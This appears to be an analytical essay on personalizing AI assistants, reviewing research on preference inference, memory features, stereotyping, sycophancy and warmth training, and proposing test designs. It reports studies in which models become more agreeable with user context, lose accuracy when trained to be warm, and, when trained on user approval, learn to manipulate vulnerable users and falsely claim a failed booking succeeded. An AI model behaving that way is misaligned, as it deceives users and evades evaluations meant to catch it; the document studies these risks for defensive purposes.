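Gârbacea thinks AI assistants should adapt to each user. Training on combined data favors the majority's tastes, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets responses that don't suit them in any of these ways. She argues that personalization would serve such users much better without making the assistant worse for anyone else. Even if most people seem satisfied with current assistants, she says, they have no personalized version to compare them with. She would personalize tone, length and format but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for all users.

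Gârbacea's case against averaging is strong, but her claim that nobody would lose depends on how well the system guesses what each user wants. A user who was happy with the default loses if the model wrongly decides that they want something else. She cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation. However, Zhang, Liu and August point out that such research usually measures something related, such as task performance, and rarely checks whether users get better replies than generic ones.

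New users are the hardest to serve because the system has almost no data about them. Gârbacea accepts that this problem remains but considers it an engineering problem, and points to methods that learn from a few examples or choose informative questions. It is plausible that these methods would work for praise, where a few direct choices reveal a lot, but less plausible for dozens of traits at once, since few users would answer that many questions.

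People's wishes also change with their mood and the task. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a system can track those separately from passing needs. OpenAI's research partly supports her. Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that most people want directness at some times and empathy at others, from a single assistant that adapts to the conversation. If so, the system should estimate what a user prefers for each kind of task, not just overall.

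Even a stable taste can fade over time, as Luca's taste for encouragement did. Suppose a user picks compliments three times in January and plain replies twice in June. If the system counts all five choices equally, the two-type method above gives a 70 per cent chance that the user likes compliments. If it halves the weight of a choice with each month that passes, the chance is 17 per cent. But if old choices lose weight quickly, someone who returns after a long break has to show their preferences again.

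A system that lacks evidence about a person may fall back on stereotypes. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans about this in spring 2025 for *Personalization Double Binds*. Black participants wanted answers tailored to their race for 16.7 per cent of questions, compared with 11.1 per cent for White participants. They also worried more about stereotyped answers, rating their concern at 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 3.6 for White participants. Women likewise wanted more tailoring by gender than men did and worried more about stereotypes. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because such users risk generic answers if they turn personalization off and stereotyped ones if they turn it on.

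They also asked 800 people to put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. The study covered demographics rather than tone, but a system that gave women more reassurance because of their names would be making the same kind of mistake. It is safer to start with the same estimate for everyone and change it only in response to each person's own choices.

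The 800 accounts also show how misleading simulated users can be. Wang and colleagues used a common research method in which a prompt tells the model something like "Keep in mind that I am Black". The model recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and to 6 per cent of simulated White users. It recommended the film to only one of 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black.

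A company that tested its assistant only on simulated users would therefore greatly overestimate how much it adapts to people. Tests of tone could go wrong in the same way, because a profile that states that someone likes encouragement is much easier to act on than months of chats about spreadsheets and curry. The company should instead run an A/B test of personalization with real users and ask them about the replies they received.

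### Offering to save a preference

A model can combine inference with user choice by asking before it acts on a lasting preference it suspects the user has. ChatGPT does this when it offers to update a user's style settings, a feature introduced with GPT-5.1. The user can accept without opening a menu, and can change or remove the preference later.

OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many requests it takes to trigger an offer. The number matters because repeated requests are much stronger evidence of a lasting preference than a single request. Suppose one user in five always wants plain replies and asks for them in half of their chats, while everyone else asks in one chat in ten, for a reason specific to that chat. After one request, the chance that the user has a lasting preference is 56 per cent. After requests in two consecutive chats, it is 86 per cent.

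Waiting for a second request before asking would spare many people an irrelevant question, but others would have to repeat themselves once. Users can quickly decline a mistaken offer, while a mistaken change made silently can affect every later reply.

The offer should name the trait and let the user limit where the change applies, as in "Should I leave out compliments from now on, or only when we're coding?" "Would you like a different style?" does neither. The system should also remember a refusal so that it doesn't keep asking.

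Such an offer also fits the new Model Spec's rule against assuming that a request is a lasting preference. Like the pre-filled pension card, it takes little effort to accept.

### What ChatGPT personalizes

OpenAI has also made its default models draw on more information without being asked. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes a model that determines when to use past chats, files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail to improve a reply. OpenAI began releasing the feature to paying subscribers in May 2026 and to free users in June, though free users' replies draw on fewer past chats.

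OpenAI illustrates the change with someone in San Francisco who asks for a new tea shop to try. The older model gives a general list of shops in the city. GPT-5.5 Instant mentions a tea house the person often visits, notes their preference for cleaner Taiwanese teas over sugary ones, and recommends different shops. Both replies have much the same casual tone, so the example shows personalized content but doesn't show how well the model can judge whether someone enjoys being complimented.

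*ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI extended its "Dreaming" memory system, which can revise memories over time. This should help when users' tastes change. But a model that remembers a preference may not act on it, as when GPT-6.2 remembered the nickname but didn't use it.

ChatGPT's memory sources feature, introduced with GPT-5.5 Instant, shows users saved memories and past chats that influenced a reply, which they can correct or delete. OpenAI says it may not show every factor. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that memories derived from a chat survive its deletion, so someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a bad week may have to delete both the chats and the memories derived from them.

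Controls like these help only people who know about them. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users about its list of saved memories in 2025, 68 per cent did not know it existed, including 55 per cent of those who had memories stored. Asking the chatbot was also unreliable. Among people who had put their name in ChatGPT's custom instructions, 39 per cent got a reply that it didn't know their name.

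Seeing personalized answers also seems to have changed people's minds. After looking through their saved memories, 91 per cent of participants said they would keep using the feature, but only 26 per cent wanted to leave personalization on at the end of the study, after seeing personalized answers to the standard questions. Some may just have been going back to their usual settings, since the researchers had told everyone to turn personalization on. Still, a company should not assume that users who agree to personalization early on will continue to want it.

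For a trait like praise, the company could explain the change in a note under the first reply it affects. The note might read "Compliments off, based on your recent requests", with a button to undo the change. People who never open the settings would see the note, and each use of the button would give the system a much clearer signal than a thumbs-down.

Some people will not want a model to infer their preferences. Simo mentions users who turn memory off and delete every chat. A system that relied entirely on inference would treat them as new users each time they returned, so they still need a setting for praise that works without memory.

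## Keeping honesty and values the same for every user

If a personalization system detects that a user dislikes being corrected, it can have the model correct them more gently or stop correcting them. The user may well prefer not to be corrected, but then they will go on believing something false.

When a company adapts how a model speaks, it may also change what the model claims, when it disagrees, and what it agrees to help with. A friendlier assistant might describe a doubtful investment as promising, leave a mistake in a user's reasoning uncorrected, or go along with a request it would otherwise refuse. Users can rarely notice this because each sees only their own version.

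### What may vary between users

An AI model can give different users different answers and still be honest. Someone with a nut allergy should get a curry recipe without nuts, and someone who takes a blood thinner should get a different answer about ibuprofen, because those facts change what the right answer is. A user's opinions don't change it, so someone who distrusts vaccines should get the same answer about how safe they are as someone who trusts them.

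Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style should vary between users. This works as long as the question includes any relevant facts about the person, such as their use of a blood thinner. They find matters of opinion harder, and ask whether agreeing with a harmless view is sycophantic at all when no answer is clearly true. If someone who loves rhyme asks whether their poem should rhyme, "yes" may be good advice for them, but it is misleading if the model presents it as a verdict it would give anyone.

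| What changes | Example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length or vocabulary | "Nearly!" instead of "No" before the same correction | When a setting, a hint or the user's history suggests it |
| Deliberately one-sided or untrue text | A speech for one side of a debate, or a character who thinks the Earth is flat | When the user explicitly asks for it |
| A slanted answer that the user takes to be straight | Telling an anxious investor that a risky plan is safe | Never |
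| Help with serious harm | Instructions for making a bomb | Never |

A reply can also mislead without saying anything false. Say someone asks whether to run a race on a sore knee, and the plain reply has two sentences of encouragement and two of warning. If the warm version shortens the warning to "listen to your body", every sentence is still true, but the user may conclude that the race is safe. A company can check for this by showing each version to a different group of people and asking them what the assistant advised. If the two groups give different answers, the setting has changed the advice as well as the tone.

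### Memory and agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether a model is more likely to side with a user when it has information about that user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask an AI model. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the researchers used these conversations to test five models.

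In the first test, the models gave personal advice on ten everyday disputes adapted from a Reddit forum. In every case, the forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5 per cent of the 300 replies checked.

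The models answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student extracted from that history. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
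| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. They didn't test the instruction and the profile separately, but a company easily could. If the instruction is the cause, the company could tell the model to use the profile for tone and relevant facts but ignore it when judging who was right.

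Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, with no personal details, sycophantic replies rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Jain told MIT News, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. A company that tests its model only on the first message will therefore probably underestimate how often it agrees with people later.

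The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Jain and colleagues estimated them with a formula that adjusts for gender and politics, so strictly speaking, each increase describes only the eight users who were neither men nor liberals. The adjustments for everyone else were not statistically significant, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference. Llama's results also leave out 38 per cent of the students' histories because the model responded to them with nonsense.

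GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, is the most encouraging case. It was given the same histories and profiles as the others but didn't become significantly more agreeable, which shows that giving a model a memory doesn't inevitably make it sycophantic. Jain and colleagues caution that other ways of personalizing GPT-5.1 might still increase sycophancy. Even with no information about the user, in 41 per cent of its replies it found no fault.

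In the second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible US government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing whether the model had seen their history. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings. But the explanations matched a student's politics more closely when the model could infer those politics from the history. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model guessed very accurately than when it made no guess.

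Models could therefore become more agreeable without knowing anything about the user, but they needed information about the user's politics to mirror those politics. Students also gave different ratings to the two explanations in 48 per cent of pairs. That number is hard to interpret because a model asked twice for "one policy" may pick two different ones even without any history. Jain and colleagues would have needed to compare pairs written without any history to see how often that happened.

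### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to sound friendlier can change the claims in its answers, even when it has no information about the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, the largest being GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same, and trained the models to imitate the results. They compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

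The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time. The warm models made more mistakes in all four subjects, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine, and the overall increase was 7.43 points. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are larger than the average for any of the four subjects.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. A warm preset may therefore do the most harm to upset users, who are also among those most likely to want it.

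Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the condition. The warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. These checks make it likely that something about the warm style caused the extra errors.

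When Ibrahim and colleagues put the same instructions to be warm in three models' system prompts instead of training them to be warm, accuracy tended to fall by less than it did with training, and the effect varied more between models and tasks. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A company that creates a Friendly preset with a prompt therefore has less reason to worry than one that trains it, but it still needs to test the preset.

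The study defined warmth broadly, including empathy, informal language and "validating language". A model that has learned to validate people will be slower to contradict them, so the results don't show that a narrower trait, such as using someone's name or opening a correct answer with a compliment, would lead to mistakes. However, keeping the facts straight in the training examples wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to make sure the rewriting had worked, and the models still became less accurate.

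One possible reason, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, where people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. A model that has learned from such conversations may become less honest when a developer trains it to be warm. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, but haven't tested either remedy.

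Standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. When OpenAI expanded its presets in November 2025, Simo wrote that the model "has the same capabilities" whichever preset a user selects. That could be true even if the model were less likely to correct a sad user under Friendly than under Efficient.

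It is unclear how much of this applies to current assistants, because the five models date from 2024 and companies now use more elaborate training than having models imitate rewritten replies. Messages that combine a factual question, a false belief and a sad remark may also be rare. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge both points but expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple methods like theirs.

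### Training on users' approval

In 2024, Williams and Carroll repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. This rewarded the model for pleasing a particular person, which the studies of memory and warmth did not do.

In the experiment where the model learned to manipulate a vulnerable 2 per cent of users, the conversations imitated therapy sessions. The simulated users described temptations such as drugs or violence and gave some background about themselves. A few had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The other users, whose backgrounds suggested independence, rewarded sensible advice. The model had to infer from the backgrounds which kind of user it was talking to.

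In another experiment, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they gave lower ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.

Williams and Carroll found it hard to detect or prevent this behavior. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores, so a company relying on those tests could have wrongly believed it had fixed the problem. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the model to subtler manipulation.

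The simulated users were simpler than real people, and their backgrounds contained convenient clues. But a personalization system is designed to find such clues, and training it on each user's approval can reward it for exploiting them. OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that real users' ratings can also favor flattery.

A company can reduce this risk by having its user-specific reward model score accuracy and willingness to disagree the same way for everyone. It should also make sure that none of the directions the model weights separately for each user amounts to "agrees with the user". Otherwise, the model will learn a high weight for agreement from the people who most enjoy being agreed with.

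### Written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI explained that hints can change a model's tone, but its truthfulness and objectivity can change only if somebody explicitly asks, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". That way, the person who asked knows about the change. Users and developers can't override hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, even by asking explicitly.

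Under these rules, a user who chooses a Friendly preset is asking only for a friendlier tone. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. But warmth training can unintentionally make a model less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec and says it treats this as a serious bug, but it still has to look for such behavior.

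Even a user who has given explicit permission may forget it. Someone who writes "always be positive about my ideas" in their custom instructions in January may not remember doing so in June, when they ask whether a contract is safe to sign. The new Spec's rule against turning a request made in one context into a lasting preference wouldn't help, because this user did ask for a lasting one. It would be safer for the assistant to apply such an instruction to brainstorming and creative work, and to remind the user of it or set it aside when their money or health is at stake.

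The October 2026 Spec gives the model more to consider. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns the model against optimizing for "immediate approval" and against privately deciding what a user "really" wants. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

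According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance on context also has the model work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for tone, since few people want to hear that a reply is short because they like short replies. It is riskier when the information changes a recommendation. Jain and colleagues recommend showing people which remembered details influenced a reply, as ChatGPT's memory sources partly do. A company could follow both pieces of advice by adapting the tone silently and telling users which details affected the substance.

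Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for divisive traits because the difficult cases are those where changing the tone starts to change the meaning, as with the runner's knee.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting while keeping its values and personality constant, as an actor remains the same person in different roles. Anthropic also asks Claude not to tell even kind white lies, though Claude may choose what to emphasize and phrase it compassionately. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

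If a user has only hinted that they want agreement, the model softens its tone and keeps the facts the same under both approaches. The approaches differ more in how easy they are to check. A rule about who may change what gives testers a clear standard, while a stable character is harder to measure but could cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A company that relies on character needs to test it under many tones, because a single tone can't show whether the values behind it are stable.

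### How much control users should have

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, make a strong case against giving everyone the same model. A few developers, often relying on feedback from fewer than 100 people, have set the norms for hundreds of millions of users. An early OpenAI system, asked what a wedding looks like, prioritized Western and American customs. A model that adapts to each person could serve people the default neglects, including those with disabilities and speakers of less common dialects.

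They also warn that personalization can confirm people's biases, sort them into categories they never agreed to, and encourage them to rely on the model too much. If many people receive answers that suit their existing views, society may become more divided.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law rules out some things, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right views and another might not. Users decide the rest, such as style and reading level.

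This arrangement works well for settling who decides, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Comforting falsehoods are mostly legal, so if a company allowed them, the three levels wouldn't stop a model from telling each user what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on truthfulness are in the middle level, and either company could change them.

In *The power of personalized AI* (2025), OpenAI argued for giving users a great deal of control. It wrote that one person's ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's "by design", and that people should decide for themselves where they want to go with it. The company also made an objective point of view the default and published a Spec so that people can tell whether a reply they dislike is a bug or a deliberate choice.

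Simo later set a limit on this. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would obviously be a bad idea. She thinks the people who are best for us also challenge us, and OpenAI is still debating where to draw the line. One reader objected in the comments that adults should decide how they relate to ChatGPT. That reader had come to see it as a friend and said its support left her with more patience for other people. Another wrote that pushback from a model can become paternalism when someone is trying to get something done.

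These comments are a fair warning that honesty doesn't require constant argument. A model can respect both readers by stating an important disagreement clearly, once, and then helping with what they asked for. It can phrase the disagreement as kindly or as bluntly as each reader likes.

Companies also have commercial reasons to personalize. Miranda Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, points out that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company gains an advantage if its assistant knows more about users than a rival's does. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to work on AI policy at Meta. She fears that pressure to make money will lead companies to use what they know about people to sell them products, shift their political views or hold their attention. Helen Toner, who published the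 essay, wrote in her introduction that companies will keep personalizing partly "to lock users into their ecosystems".

In its Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimize replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. That answers part of Bogen's concern, but outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI keeps this commitment. She notes that Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying personalized advertising there. A company could make its promise more credible by letting independent testers compare what its assistant tells different users.

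Someone could still object that a fixed character imposes its maker's taste on everyone. This objection is strongest when many traits are fixed. A company that requires its assistant to be witty, curious and informal with every user is imposing a taste, but one that only requires it to tell everyone the same facts, point out serious mistakes and refuse the same dangerous requests leaves nearly all of its manner open. Even these few requirements involve some judgment, because cultures differ on how directly a person should disagree. But the company can leave the wording to the user's taste, as long as the user understands that the assistant disagrees.

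### Testing across settings

A company can test all its settings the way suggested for single controls, by sending the same requests at every position. Bogen warns that personalization undermines ordinary testing, which usually examines a model without the personal information it will have when people use it. So the company has to test profiles as well as presets.

Suppose it asks 1,000 factual questions under the default and again under "warm".

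| | Right under "warm" | Wrong under "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the default | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong under the default | 10 | 90 |

The warm setting gets 130 questions wrong and the default 100, a net loss of 3 points. Only the 50 questions on which they differ reveal anything about the setting. If it made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go wrong under either version, like a coin toss. A standard measure of how far the split departs from chance is

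z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2.

A z above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. If the company had asked each version a different set of 1,000 questions and found these same error rates, z would have been only 2.1, so using the same questions makes a difference between versions easier to detect.

Testing ChatGPT's six presets and the eight non-default positions of its controls takes 14 comparisons. At the usual threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly even. Raising the z threshold to about 2.9 corrects for this, and the warm setting would still fail.

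Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a setting is harmless. If the 50 questions had divided evenly, the true effect could still be a loss or gain of up to 1.4 points. The company should decide in advance how much loss it would accept. To rule out a loss of more than 1 point, it would need about 2,000 questions, even if the errors divided evenly.

The company should also ask each question plainly, with a false belief, with a sad remark, and with both. The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a test with only plain questions would miss much of the damage. For profiles, the company can use real histories from people who have agreed to it, because simulated users have predicted the effects of personalization poorly. It should compare each history with unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a long conversation.

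**Disagreement.** The company needs to test the model on disputes in which the user was right as well as ones in which the user was wrong. The user was wrong in all ten of Jain and colleagues' disputes, so a model that blamed everyone would have had a perfect score. Suppose the default criticizes 60 per cent of users who were wrong and 10 per cent of those who were right, while a blunt setting criticizes 90 and 40 per cent. The blunt setting catches more mistakes, but it is no better at telling who was wrong, because the gap is 50 points in both cases. The company can also present the same quarrel from each person's point of view. If the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is taking the side of whoever is asking.

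The test for refusals should include both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The model might help with too much on a friendly setting and too little on a formal one. Refusals can legitimately differ by age, since OpenAI's Spec adds safeguards for users under 18, but they should not differ by tone or political views.

The company can test long conversations by asking the same questions at the first, twentieth and hundredth messages. A single-message test wouldn't reveal that a model corrects a false belief at the start but accepts it an hour later.

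Averages can conceal harm to a small group here as well. If a setting harms 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 38 people has a 46 per cent chance of including none of them. The company would need about 150 people to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one. A more efficient approach is to seek out, with users' permission, histories that suggest loneliness, dependence or delusion, and to examine those results separately.

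If a setting fails, the company can still keep the tone. It can have the model write its answer without the preset or the user's opinions, then rewrite it in the tone the user prefers, and have a second model check that no claim or warning has disappeared. Unlike training on rewritten replies, this method settles the facts before the model changes the tone. It costs more and takes longer, so the company might reserve it for questions about health, money, law and personal disputes. If a warning is missing from the rewrite, the assistant should send the original answer.
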